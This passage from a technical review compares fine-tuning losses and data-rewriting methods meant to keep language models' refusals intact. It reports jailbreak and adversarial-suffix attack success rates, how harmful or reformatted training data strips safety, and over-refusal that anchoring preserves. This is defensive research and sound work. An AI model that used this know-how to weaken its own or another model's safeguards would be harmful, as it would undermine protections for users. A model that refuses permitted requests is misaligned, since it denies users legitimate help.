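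| Average of three | 63.71 | 63.52 | 64.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct only | 63.55 | 64.29 | 64.07 |
| Zephyr-7B-sft-full only | 63.65 | 64.18 | 64.07 |
| Yi-6B-Chat only | 63.59 | 62.95 | 64.13 |
| Lowest of three | 63.61 | 64.13 | 64.05 |
| Highest of three | 63.64 | 64.30 | 63.91 |

(The paper labels all of these as last-epoch scores, but several of the UltraChat and ShareGPT figures match the averages over epochs in its main table.)

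Every version beat SFT, which is good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on a lucky choice of aligned models. On UltraChat and ShareGPT, the choice of scoring model made little difference. On OpenHermes, the standard recipe of averaging three models was far from the best, and did worse than using either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Zephyr alone.

On OpenHermes, using the lowest score and using the highest score both gave better results than using the average, by 0.61 and 0.78 points. For any response, the average lies between those two scores, and so does the resulting weight at any given target-model score. It is hard to see why the average should do worse than both, so differences of this size between runs on OpenHermes are probably mostly noise. The gain of 1.58 points over SFT is larger, but not by a wide margin.

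PoFT gives a response less weight as the target model learns it, which could also slow overfitting by itself, whatever the aligned models' scores are. Giving every response the same fixed aligned score would show how much the aligned models contribute, but Fan and colleagues don't report such a run.

### PoFT against imitation

Aligned models can be used more directly by having them write the responses. Fan and colleagues had each of their three aligned models answer the OpenHermes prompts, then trained Mistral-7B on the new answers with ordinary SFT. With the original responses, SFT had given a leaderboard score of 61.94 and PoFT 63.52.

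Replacing the responses with Yi's answers lowered the score to 60.18, but answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised it to 63.16 and answers by Zephyr raised it to 62.30. They report that replacing the responses led to "performance degradation", which the figures support only for Yi. These results are better for imitation than they may seem, because GPT-4 wrote most of the original OpenHermes responses and the replacements came from models with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

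The case for PoFT is stronger when each aligned model is compared with itself, once as a writer and once as the only scorer.

| Aligned model | SFT on its answers | PoFT with its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.16 | 64.29 |
| Zephyr-7B-sft-full | 62.30 | 64.18 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 60.18 | 62.95 |

PoFT scores higher in all three comparisons, by 1.13 to 2.77 points. So for a developer who already has responses from a strong model, scoring them with a smaller model seems better than having the smaller model rewrite them. These comparisons don't show whether PoFT also beats imitation when the teacher is stronger than whoever wrote the data, or when the developer filters the teacher's answers first.

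The choice of test may also have disadvantaged imitation. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation changes a model's style much more than its knowledge, and the leaderboard barely measures style. Fan and colleagues don't give MT-Bench or AlpacaEval scores for the models trained on regenerated answers.

Zephyr had the lowest leaderboard score of the three teachers (58.17, against 60.30 for Yi), but its answers made better training data than Yi's. Zephyr and the target model both come from Mistral-7B-v0.1, so Zephyr's wording may have been closer to the target model's own. This is only a guess, because there was just one run per teacher.

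### PoFT against filtering

A developer can also remove weak responses before training instead of giving them less weight. Fan and colleagues tested three existing filters on OpenHermes, removing 20% of the data with each. IFD measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. InsTag uses a trained tagger to count the topics and intentions in an example, and Deita uses a scorer trained with ChatGPT's help to rate complexity and quality. The researchers also filtered by the aligned models' own scores.

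| Filter | SFT | PoFT | Gain from PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.94 | 63.52 | 1.58 |
| Aligned models' scores | 62.14 | 64.69 | 2.55 |
| IFD | 64.71 | 64.95 | 0.24 |
| InsTag | 64.04 | 64.27 | 0.23 |
| Deita | 64.31 | 64.49 | 0.18 |

Ordinary SFT after any of the three existing filters beat PoFT on the full dataset. IFD alone raised the SFT score by 2.77 points, and adding PoFT raised it by only another 0.24. Fan and colleagues emphasise that filtering and PoFT can be combined, but most of PoFT's advantage disappears after good filtering. A developer who can only do one of the two should probably filter.

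Filtering by the aligned models' scores is the most direct test of whether those scores identify good data, and its results are mixed. When the researchers kept different fractions of the highest-scoring responses, SFT did best with the top 40%, better than with all the data. But in the comparison above, this filter improved SFT by only 0.20 points, far less than the other three did.

PoFT's gain also grew from 1.58 to 2.55 points after filtering by these scores. This conflicts with Fan and colleagues' explanation that PoFT helps most when the aligned scores are widely spread, because removing the lowest-scoring responses narrows that spread and should have reduced the gain. The discrepancy could be due to chance or to some benefit of PoFT that doesn't come from judging data quality.

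### Later work on similar losses

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments or published a comparison between PoFT and newer SFT losses. Newer papers usually compare their methods with one another. *PriFT* (2026) uses baselines such as DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the target model already gives that token. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares its method with DFT and with iw-SFT, which reweights responses using the ratio between the target model's probabilities and a reference model's. Several of the methods listed in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) also base their weights on the target model's own probabilities or uncertainty. Comparing PoFT directly with these methods would show whether its outside models are worth the extra work.

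Some later results support parts of the reasoning behind PoFT. *InfoSFT* (2026) describes an ideal rule for weighting training examples when the probabilities of the expert that produced them are known. The rule gives more weight to examples that have high probability under the expert and low probability under the target model, and gives no further reinforcement to examples that are already more probable under the target model than under the expert. PoFT, which uses aligned models in place of the expert, follows the first part of this rule but only weakens the reinforcement in the second case.

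Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* and found that perplexity consistently predicted SFT's effectiveness, often better than the similarity between the training data and the test did. This makes it plausible that likelihood scores carry useful information about data, but it is weaker evidence that they can rank individual responses within one dataset, as PoFT requires. Li and colleagues found that the best loss depends on how well a model already knows the subject, so results from two base models on general instruction data may not carry over to specialised tasks.

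### Refusals went untested

Fan and colleagues recorded only leaderboard scores, not refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or over-refusal. They trained on Alpaca and Dolly, the datasets that had weakened safety training in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, but neither of their target models had safety training to weaken.

TruthfulQA, one of the six leaderboard tests, is the closest to a safety measure. Its questions invite a popular but false answer, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. PoFT improved on SFT in all six comparisons, by 1.36 and 1.54 points on OpenHermes and by 0.33 or less on the other datasets. But a TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of whether a model refuses to cause harm. The safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 51.64, while the base Llama-3-8B scored higher, between 54.93 and 56.84, after ordinary SFT on the three datasets, none of which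 is a safety dataset.

TruthfulQA scores can also change little when other behaviour changes a lot. In one comparison from *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, training with iw-SFT lowered a model's TruthfulQA score only from 66.10 to 63.67. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, fell from 73.94 to 43.92.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) study how the loss affects safety when models are fine-tuned on harmless data. A useful experiment for PoFT would train a safety-trained model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca with each loss, and compare the attack success rate and over-refusal before and after. There is little reason to expect PoFT to protect refusals in that test, because the harmless lists and maths solutions that did the most damage in He and colleagues' experiments are clear, ordinary text.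 Many of them would probably be quite predictable to aligned models, so PoFT would hardly discount them.

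## Losses that hold a model to its aligned starting point

A developer who needs database queries in a particular format can't always choose training responses that better preserve alignment, but the loss can still limit how much those responses change the model. The usual method is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and make the model learn less from a token or an example once it has moved away from that copy.

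### PoFT with the starting copy in place of outside models

PoFT's weight shows the basic mechanism. Suppose the starting copy replaces the outside aligned models, and let $r_0$ be its mean log-likelihood for a response. The weight on that response becomes

$$\tau=\sigma(r_0-r_\theta)=\frac{P_0}{P_0+P},$$

where $P_0$ is the response's geometric mean token probability before training and $P$ is its current value. The two models are identical at first, so every example starts with a weight of 0.50, whether it is good or bad. The weight then falls as the response becomes more likely than it was at the start. It no longer says anything about the quality of the data, only about how far training has already gone.

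In the earlier distance problem, the terse dataset answer had a typical token probability of 0.12. Once training has raised that to 0.60, its weight is 0.17. The answer in the target model's own wording started at 0.74, and at 0.95 its weight is still 0.44. The loss therefore mostly restrains learning from unfamiliar text, which changes the model most.

A loss weighted by a response's mean log-likelihood would protect refusals poorly, because averaging hides changes to the opening. If training makes each of the first five tokens of a 200-token response 30 times as likely and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean log-likelihood rises by only 0.085 and the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.48. If safety depends heavily on how a response opens, the loss has to restrain tokens individually.

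### A separate limit for each token

Qi and colleagues designed such a loss in their 2024 work on shallow safety alignment. With $p_0$ for the starting copy, it is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

The constant $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss holds the token at position $t$. The gradient for each token is the SFT gradient multiplied by

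$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\right)=\frac{2}{1+(p_\theta/p_0)^{\beta_t}}.$$

For a one-token response with $\beta_t=1$, this weight is twice what PoFT would give with the starting copy as its reference. On longer responses the losses differ because PoFT computes one weight from an average over the whole response, while this loss computes one for each token. The factor $2/\beta_t$ makes each weight 1 at the start, so training begins as ordinary SFT.

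The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. The table shows the weight for a training token whose probability was 0.02 before fine-tuning.

| Current probability | First token (β = 0.5) | Tokens 2–5 (β = 2) | Later tokens (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.03 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
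| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.002 | 0.83 |

If the token is the third in the response, learning has almost stopped by the time its probability reaches 0.10, and at 0.60 the gradient is about one five-hundredth of SFT's. If it is the thirtieth, the gradient at 0.60 is still 83% of SFT's. The weight rises above 1 when training has made a token less likely, which helps the token recover. But the weight is never negative, so the loss can slow a token's rise but can't reverse it.

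As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the loss becomes cross-entropy. When $\beta_t$ is very large, the loss raises a token's probability only if it has fallen below its starting value. Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from a reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty at every position, where $\beta_t$ is the strength of the penalty, as $\beta$ is in DPO.

This loss compares the two models only on the training prompts and has no term for harmful requests. It therefore protects refusals only to the extent that preserving how the model opens ordinary responses also preserves its refusals.

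### How much of the protection comes from warm-up

In the main comparison, after training on harmless dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR) was 3.2% with the constrained loss and 23.4% with SFT. But the constrained runs also used a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, and the SFT runs did not. An appendix tests the loss and the warm-up separately.

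| Task and measure | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries, ASR | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries, ASR | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K, ASR | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Dialogue summaries, task score | 51.7 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Database queries, task score | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 41.7% | 41.6% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

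Warm-up alone gave nearly all of the protection, and the constrained loss lowered maths accuracy by about four points. On summaries, the constrained loss without warm-up was no safer than SFT. These results therefore support the shallow-safety account less strongly than the main comparison suggests. The results for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT add little evidence, because SFT had hardly reduced its safety.

The constraint matters when the data are harmful. After training on 100 harmful examples, the Llama-2 model's attack success rate was 88.9% with SFT, 89.4% with SFT and warm-up, and 4.6% with the constrained loss and warm-up.

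Warm-up probably helps so much on harmless data because the damage happens very early. After only ten SFT updates on database queries, the ASR had reached 13.6%, compared with 14.9% after more than 600. For summaries the figures were 22.1% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a chat model gives high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the task data start directly with the answer. The first few tokens therefore produce unusually large gradients, and these updates may also disturb the openings of refusals. The constrained loss gives every token a weight of 1 at that point, so it doesn't restrain the updates. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that gentler training settings prevent much of the damage.

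### PACT: protecting particular words

Refusals rely on particular words as well as particular positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss called PACT that protects those words. Besides the training data, PACT requires the safety-trained model that fine-tuning starts from, the base model from which that model was trained, and a set of harmful prompts.

The starting copy first responds to the harmful prompts. At each step of its responses, the researchers compare the probabilities that it and the base model give to every token in the vocabulary. A token gets a higher safety score the more probability the starting copy gives it, on average, relative to the base model. The 50 highest-scoring tokens become the protected set. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or", "but" and a comma.

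To check that these safety tokens matter, the researchers raised the tokens' scores at every step of generation in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas it was 35.0% when they raised the scores of 50 random tokens instead. Blocking the safety tokens increased the ASR to 41.5%. Boosting "I" and "cannot" on every prompt could also make a model refuse harmless requests, which this test would not detect.

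During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+3\,L_{\text{KL}}^{\text{safety}}.$$

At each position in the response, the penalty is a KL divergence from the starting copy to the target model over the protected tokens. PACT first multiplies the starting copy's probabilities by the safety scores and rescales them, but it doesn't do this to the target model's probabilities. The penalty therefore isn't at its minimum when the two models are identical. As well as keeping the target model close to the starting copy, PACT slightly favours the tokens most typical of refusals because of this weighting.

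Harmful training data can also make the starting copy a poor reference, because it may no longer predict a refusal when given a harmful prompt followed by half of a compliant answer. PACT therefore mixes in the starting copy's predictions from the response so far without the prompt. The share of these no-prompt predictions depends on how widely the probabilities spread over the protected tokens. By the paper's formula, this share is between about 27% and 73% near the start of a response and shrinks later.

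Wang and colleagues mostly tested PACT on mixtures of 4,500 harmless task examples and 500 harmful ones. The table gives the results when the task was GSM8K. ASR is the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Accuracy before | SFT | Constrained | PACT | ASR before | SFT | Constrained | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.56% | 81.65% | 55.95% | 80.89% | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
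| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.39% | 75.59% | 77.56% | 75.82% | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 42.76% | 46.40% | 43.67% | 44.20% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 73.54% | 75.74% | 78.62% | 79.76% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

Models trained with PACT were much safer than those trained with the constrained loss in all four cases, with similar or better accuracy in most. For two models, the attack success rate ended below its starting value, as one might expect from a penalty that favours refusals. The main results cover only task accuracy and attack success, so they don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

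The results provide little evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because SFT did almost no damage to safety in the one test without harmful data. That test trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, and SFT raised the HarmBench ASR only from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT lowered it to 6.0%, but its accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 90.9% for SFT.

Protecting only a small set of words also contributes little to PACT's success. With 10% harmful data in the news task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave a HarmBench ASR of 73.0%, and limiting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens lowered it only to 69.0%. Weighting those tokens by their safety scores lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the no-prompt predictions lowered it to 10.5%. The no-prompt predictions thus helped most, but they were designed for harmful examples, which an ordinary dataset may not contain.

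On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PACT took 1.60 times as long as SFT and used 1.82 times the memory (34.0 GB against 18.7 GB). The constrained loss took 1.48 times as long as SFT and used 21.9 GB.

### Tightening the anchor when the risk is higher

A fixed anchor treats a recipe and a bomb-making guide alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead adjust its strength during training with an estimate of risk, $s$, between 0 and 1:

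$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta=0.1+0.8\,s.$$

When the estimated risk is zero, the loss is 90% cross-entropy and 10% a KL penalty for moving away from the starting copy. At the highest risk the proportions are reversed. (The main text puts the target model first in the KL divergence, while the implementation notes put the starting copy first. The choice affects which changes the penalty punishes most.)

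The researchers estimate risk in two ways. One uses a simple classifier to predict, from the starting copy's internal state at the end of the prompt, whether the response will be harmful. Across the model families tested, the classifier ranked a harmful example above a harmless one more than 90% of the time. The other uses a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, to grade responses from the starting copy and the target model for harm.

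Goel and colleagues tested five models on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on GSM8K, which contains nothing harmful.

| Model | ASR, SFT | Constrained | Adaptive | Accuracy before | SFT | Constrained | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 29.00% | 22.33% | 19.00% | 86.66% | 65.81% | 68.98% | 69.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.33% | 3.67% | 2.67% | 79.38% | 73.62% | 75.06% | 77.18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.67% | 1.33% | 1.00% | 72.55% | 62.77% | 64.97% | 65.49% |
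| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.33% | 12.67% | 11.67% | 89.16% | 74.07% | 79.30% | 78.54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.00% | 20.00% | 13.33% | 64.67% | 66.64% | 72.86% | 70.21% |

This is better evidence for anchoring on harmless data than the Llama-2 experiments. The average ASR was 16.1% with SFT, 12.0% with the constrained loss and 9.5% with adaptive regularisation. However, the protection varied between models. In a separate experiment, Phi-3.5-mini had an ASR of about 1% before training, so an ASR of 19% is a large loss of safety. Adaptive regularisation's lead over the constrained loss was one percentage point or less on three of the five models, which is at most three responses out of 300.

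SFT on maths problems lowered four of the five models' accuracy in maths by 6 to 21 points. The anchored models did better partly because they learned less from this harmful training. A task that the models needed to learn would be a harder test of whether anchoring hinders learning.

It is also unclear how much the adaptive part contributes on harmless data. If the risk estimate stays near zero on maths problems, as it should, the method is close to SFT with a small fixed KL penalty, which a developer could apply without estimating risk. A risk estimate would probably also miss the harmless lists and maths solutions that did the most damage in He and colleagues' experiments.

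The risk estimate is more useful when some of the data are harmful. When 1% to 9% of an Alpaca mixture was harmful, SFT gave ASRs of 63% to 95%, the constrained loss 3% to 12%, and the adaptive method 1% to 9%. Win rates for ordinary instruction following were mostly within a few points of SFT's.

Training with the classifier took no longer than SFT but used about twice the memory, and the judge added 17.5% to the training time. Storing the starting copy's predictions in advance reduced the memory to 1.25 times SFT's with the classifier and 1.05 times with the judge. This works best for small datasets because the predictions take up so much storage. Goel and colleagues estimate that 300 examples of 2,048 tokens need about 74 GB with a 32,000-token vocabulary, so 15,000 examples would need about 3.7 TB.

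### PriFT and other losses that favour familiar tokens

DFT and similar losses also weight tokens by a model's probabilities, but they are designed to improve task performance and generalisation. Under DFT, a token's weight is its current probability, which might start at 0.02 and grow to 0.60 as the model learns it. Under the constrained loss, the weight instead starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely.

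DFT's rule can reinforce itself, because tokens the model already favours get larger updates and then larger weights. *PriFT* avoids this by taking the weights from the starting copy, so the same token keeps a weight of 0.02 throughout training. In one experiment, its researchers trained the base model Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. Average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.40% before training, 33.37% after SFT, 29.59% with DFT's weights and 35.81% with the same rule applied to the starting copy's probabilities. The more fine-tuning the copy supplying the weights had already had, the smaller the benefit.

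A second version of PriFT selects tokens by cumulative probability to avoid favouring only the easiest ones. The reported tests cover mathematics, code and medical questions, but not safety.

PriFT might still protect refusals in a safety-trained model. From the first update, when the constrained loss provides no restraint, PriFT would give very little weight to an abrupt opening to which the starting copy assigns a low probability. But familiar openings such as "Here is" would keep most of their weight. Only a safety test before and after fine-tuning could show how much this helps.

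Two related losses add a KL penalty. ASFT, which is unrelated to the safety method AsFT, combines DFT's weights with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. PriFT's comparison with ASFT measures task performance, so it doesn't show whether the penalty preserves refusals. Dynamic Safety Shaping is explicitly a safety method. As Goel and colleagues describe it, a guard model scores each part of a training response, and the loss shifts from cross-entropy on safe parts to a KL penalty on unsafe ones. They report that it restores safety without reducing task performance, but needs a lot of compute because it queries the guard repeatedly.

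### When the starting copy is wrong

Holding a model to its starting point also preserves its faults. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had an attack success rate of 23.6% before any fine-tuning, and a loss that prevented all change would keep it there. Unnecessary refusals would persist too. To fix a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process, for example, the training responses have to replace "I cannot" with an opening such as "You can use", and the constrained loss limits changes to those opening tokens most tightly. It can penalize this correction just as it would a weakening of safety, because both raise the probability of an opening that used to be unlikely.

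Anchors can also keep a model from learning a useful task. When Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 for every token, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 2.1% on GSM8K after training, compared with 25.5% before training and 41.7% after SFT. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 56.56% on GSM8K before training, 55.95% after training with the constrained loss, and 81.65% after SFT. The same model scored 89.16% before training in Goel and colleagues' tests, so much of SFT's gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. Failing to learn a format is still a drawback, because people often fine-tune models for that purpose.

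These failures are a reason to anchor selectively. Limiting the strong constraint to the first five tokens recovered most of Llama-2's maths learning, and PACT allowed nearly all of Qwen's. A developer could also use a weaker anchor on examples that correct a known fault, or correct the fault first and use the corrected model as the starting copy for later training. Neither of these two approaches has direct support yet, because the main experiments on these losses measure attack success and task performance, not whether old faults persist.

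## Rewriting the training responses in the model's own words

Anchored losses limit how much a model learns from unfamiliar text. A developer can instead make the text more familiar before running ordinary SFT. In self-rewriting, the starting copy rewrites each training response in its own words, and the target model learns from the rewritten versions.

### How self-rewriting works

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) call the method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a name that later researchers reused for a different method. The starting copy receives a prompt from the dataset, the dataset's response labelled as a reference answer, and the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." For maths problems, a script compares the final answer in the new response with the original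 one. If they match, the rewritten response goes into the training set; otherwise, the original stays. The developer then removes the reference answer from the prompt and runs SFT on the resulting pairs.

If $p_0$ is the starting copy and $y$ is the original response to a prompt $x$, the new training response $y'$ is

$$\tilde y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x,y),\qquad y'=\begin{cases}\tilde y & \text{if the final answers match,}\\ y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

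Some rewrites change a response much more than others. One Alpaca prompt asks for three types of machine learning algorithm, and the dataset's response names them in one sentence. Llama-2-7b-chat's version starts with "I can name three types" and continues with a numbered list that explains each one. For a GSM8K solution, Llama-2-7b-chat only adds "Here is the response:" and joins three lines of arithmetic into a paragraph.

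He et al. had made harmless Alpaca responses more damaging by changing only their format. Self-rewriting also changes mostly the form, but brings it closer to how the model normally writes. In these examples, it also gives abrupt answers the kind of introduction a chat model normally writes. If fine-tuning weakens safety by changing how responses begin, that introduction may matter more than the rest of the rewrite.

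A rewritten response is still not quite what the model would have written without help, because the reference answer shapes it. Wu, Tam and colleagues measured perplexity and found that rephrased MATH solutions were only slightly more predictable to Llama 3 than the originals, and much less predictable than its own solutions.

### Llama-2 after training on original and rewritten responses

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA on seven datasets, once with the original responses and once with rewritten ones. They measured safety by the safe rate, the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the model declined, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the safe rate. They sent each request with and without an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text meant to make the model comply. They also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval to text-davinci-003's.

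Before fine-tuning, the model responded safely to 99.81% of the plain requests and 88.85% of the jailbreak requests, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 66.04%.

| Training data | Plain safe rate, original | Rewritten | Jailbreak safe rate, original | Rewritten | AlpacaEval, original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 82.12% | 87.12% | 54.81% | 65.58% | 23.38% | 66.73% |
| OpenFunctions (function calls) | 98.27% | 99.23% | 87.31% | 94.42% | 35.49% | 67.66% |
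| MagiCoder (code) | 96.73% | 97.88% | 83.65% | 88.65% | 76.52% | 76.09% |
| Alpaca | 86.54% | 96.15% | 52.69% | 86.15% | 27.62% | 65.07% |
| Dolly | 81.73% | 97.31% | 26.54% | 72.69% | 22.09% | 57.52% |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 81.35% | 94.42% | 58.08% | 78.08% | 41.34% | 59.38% |
| OpenHermes | 91.54% | 95.96% | 61.54% | 87.50% | 65.28% | 72.91% |

(The paper's main table combines results from two wordings of the rewriting instruction in its Dolly row. The Dolly figures here all come from the standard wording. The other wording gave similar results.)

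Rewriting the responses improved the safe rates on both plain and jailbreak requests for all seven datasets. On Alpaca and OpenHermes, it prevented nearly all of the drop in the safe rate on jailbreak requests. The smallest differences mean little. For example, the gain on plain requests after OpenFunctions training amounts to about five of AdvBench's 520 requests.

Rewriting helped least on GSM8K, where the jailbreak safe rate fell by 34 points with the original responses and 23 points with rewritten ones. One likely cause is that maths leaves little room for rewording, as the GSM8K example and the perplexity measurements suggest. Another is the final-answer check, which restores the original response whenever the model makes a mistake in its rewrite. Longer training is probably not the main reason, because the OpenHermes run had about as many updates.

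The safety measurements could favour rewriting because they rely on keyword matching. This can miss refusals worded in a new way, and a model trained on text in its own style is more likely to keep using "I cannot". Some of the measured difference could therefore be in phrasing rather than safety. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cover only one set of harmful requests and fixed suffixes. The tests also don't measure over-refusal.

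The model still learned its tasks when trained on rewritten responses. Training on the original GSM8K solutions raised accuracy from 29.4% to 31.9%, and training on rewritten solutions raised it to 34.4%. The function-calling score rose from 19.6% to 34.8% with the original data and to 36.6% with rewritten data. The coding score was slightly lower with rewritten data than with the original (18.3% against 18.9%), a difference of one problem out of 164.

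Rewriting the responses also reduced the damage to other skills, though not always by much. Training on function calls lowered maths accuracy from 29.4% to 21.5% with the original responses, but only to 29.1% with rewritten ones. Training on code lowered the function-call score from 19.6% to 3.6% with the original responses and to 8.0% with rewritten ones.

### Full fine-tuning, Llama 3 and partly rewritten data

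Most of these experiments used LoRA on one 7B model. Yang and colleagues also trained all of that model's weights, and used LoRA on a larger Llama-2 model and on Llama 3.

| Model and training data | Plain safe rate before | Original | Rewritten | Jailbreak safe rate before | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, all weights, GSM8K | 99.81% | 84.62% | 88.46% | 88.85% | 37.31% | 63.46% |
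| Llama-2-13b-chat, LoRA, GSM8K | 99.81% | 94.42% | 97.31% | 98.85% | 88.27% | 94.42% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoRA, OpenFunctions | 95.58% | 88.85% | 92.12% | 94.81% | 79.81% | 96.15% |

Again, rewriting helped in every case, but after full fine-tuning the 7B model still complied with more than a third of the jailbreak requests. Llama 3's jailbreak result is hard to interpret because, after training on rewritten data, the model was safer with the adversarial suffix than without it. The suffix was evidently not working as a jailbreak. The result on plain requests is more informative. Rewriting raised the safety rate from 88.85% to 92.12%, which recovers about half of the safety lost in fine-tuning.

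In another test, the researchers varied the proportion of rewritten responses from none to all. As the proportion rose, the fine-tuned model's answers to the AdvBench requests became more similar to the starting copy's, its weights moved less, and its maths, safety and AlpacaEval results tended to improve. Training on more examples had the opposite effect. The steady trend makes it less likely that the benefit came from one lucky run, and it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models whose weights moved further tended to be less safe. But rewritten responses can differ from the originals in length, detail and opening, as well as in how familiar they are to the model, and changing the proportion changes all of these together.

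### Familiar wording and task learning

Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effect of familiar wording from the effect of extra detail. They had GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 answer each training question and then paraphrase the answer. They sorted the versions into two sets, one with low perplexity for the target model and one with high perplexity. Both sets were meant to have the same meaning and a similar level of detail.

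Across two target models, two sources of responses and three datasets, training on the more familiar (lower-perplexity) set gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 30.3% after training on the more familiar set of GPT-4's answers to MATH algebra problems (perplexity 2.10) and 23.1% after training on the less familiar set (4.66). The difference was only 0.1 points for Llama-2-13b-chat on commonsense questions from ECQA. Paraphrasing could have introduced awkward wording or mistakes, so familiarity may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

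The source of the responses also affected skills outside the training task. Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K problems before training. It solved 25.8% after training on human explanations for ECQA, and 46.2% after training on GPT-4's explanations for the same questions. This resembles what Yang and colleagues found, except that the responses came from another model instead of the one being trained. Ren and colleagues argue that one language model's writing is similar to what another would produce, so a developer can use a different model for the rewriting.

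Mistral rewrote the human solutions to GSM8K in its own style, guided by two examples of its own correct answers. Training on the rewrites gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the human solutions and 59.7% for GPT-4's solutions. Familiar wording helped, but GPT-4's solutions still worked better. These experiments measured task learning but not refusals, and the imitation experiments with o1-mini and DeepSeek's models give good reason not to assume that the best teacher for a task is also the safest.

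### Keeping old behaviour with self-written data

Self-rewriting trains the model only on the prompts in the task dataset, which may contain no harmful requests. A developer can add the starting copy's responses to other prompts, so that training also covers behaviour missing from the task data. This is a form of replay, which mixes old data into training to prevent forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model can replace pretraining data in replay without loss of performance, though this result concerns forgetting in general rather than refusals. *GR-SAP* (2026) applies the idea to safety by prompting a model to generate data that resemble its original alignment data, filtering them, and using them during later fine-tuning.

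Whether the copy that writes the responses stays frozen seems to matter. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), SFT on safe answers that the models had generated before training slightly reduced their compliance with harmful requests. Compliance also did not rise when a frozen teacher kept supplying the same 20 safe answers. It did rise under recursive self-distillation, where the teacher is the model in training and changes along with it. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model and has each new version rewrite the next dataset should therefore measure safety after every round, even if the first round was harmless.

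### ThinkSafe: a model writes its own safety data

Rewriting requires a good response to start from, but lists of harmful requests usually come without safe answers, and many reasoning models comply with such requests. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model write the safe answers from scratch.

For each harmful prompt, the starting copy receives an extra instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." It then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It responds to harmless prompts as usual. The researchers discard any response that Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, labels unsafe. They then remove the extra instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts and responses, so that it learns to give the same refusals without being told that the request is harmful. The harmless prompts are meant to preserve ordinary helpfulness.

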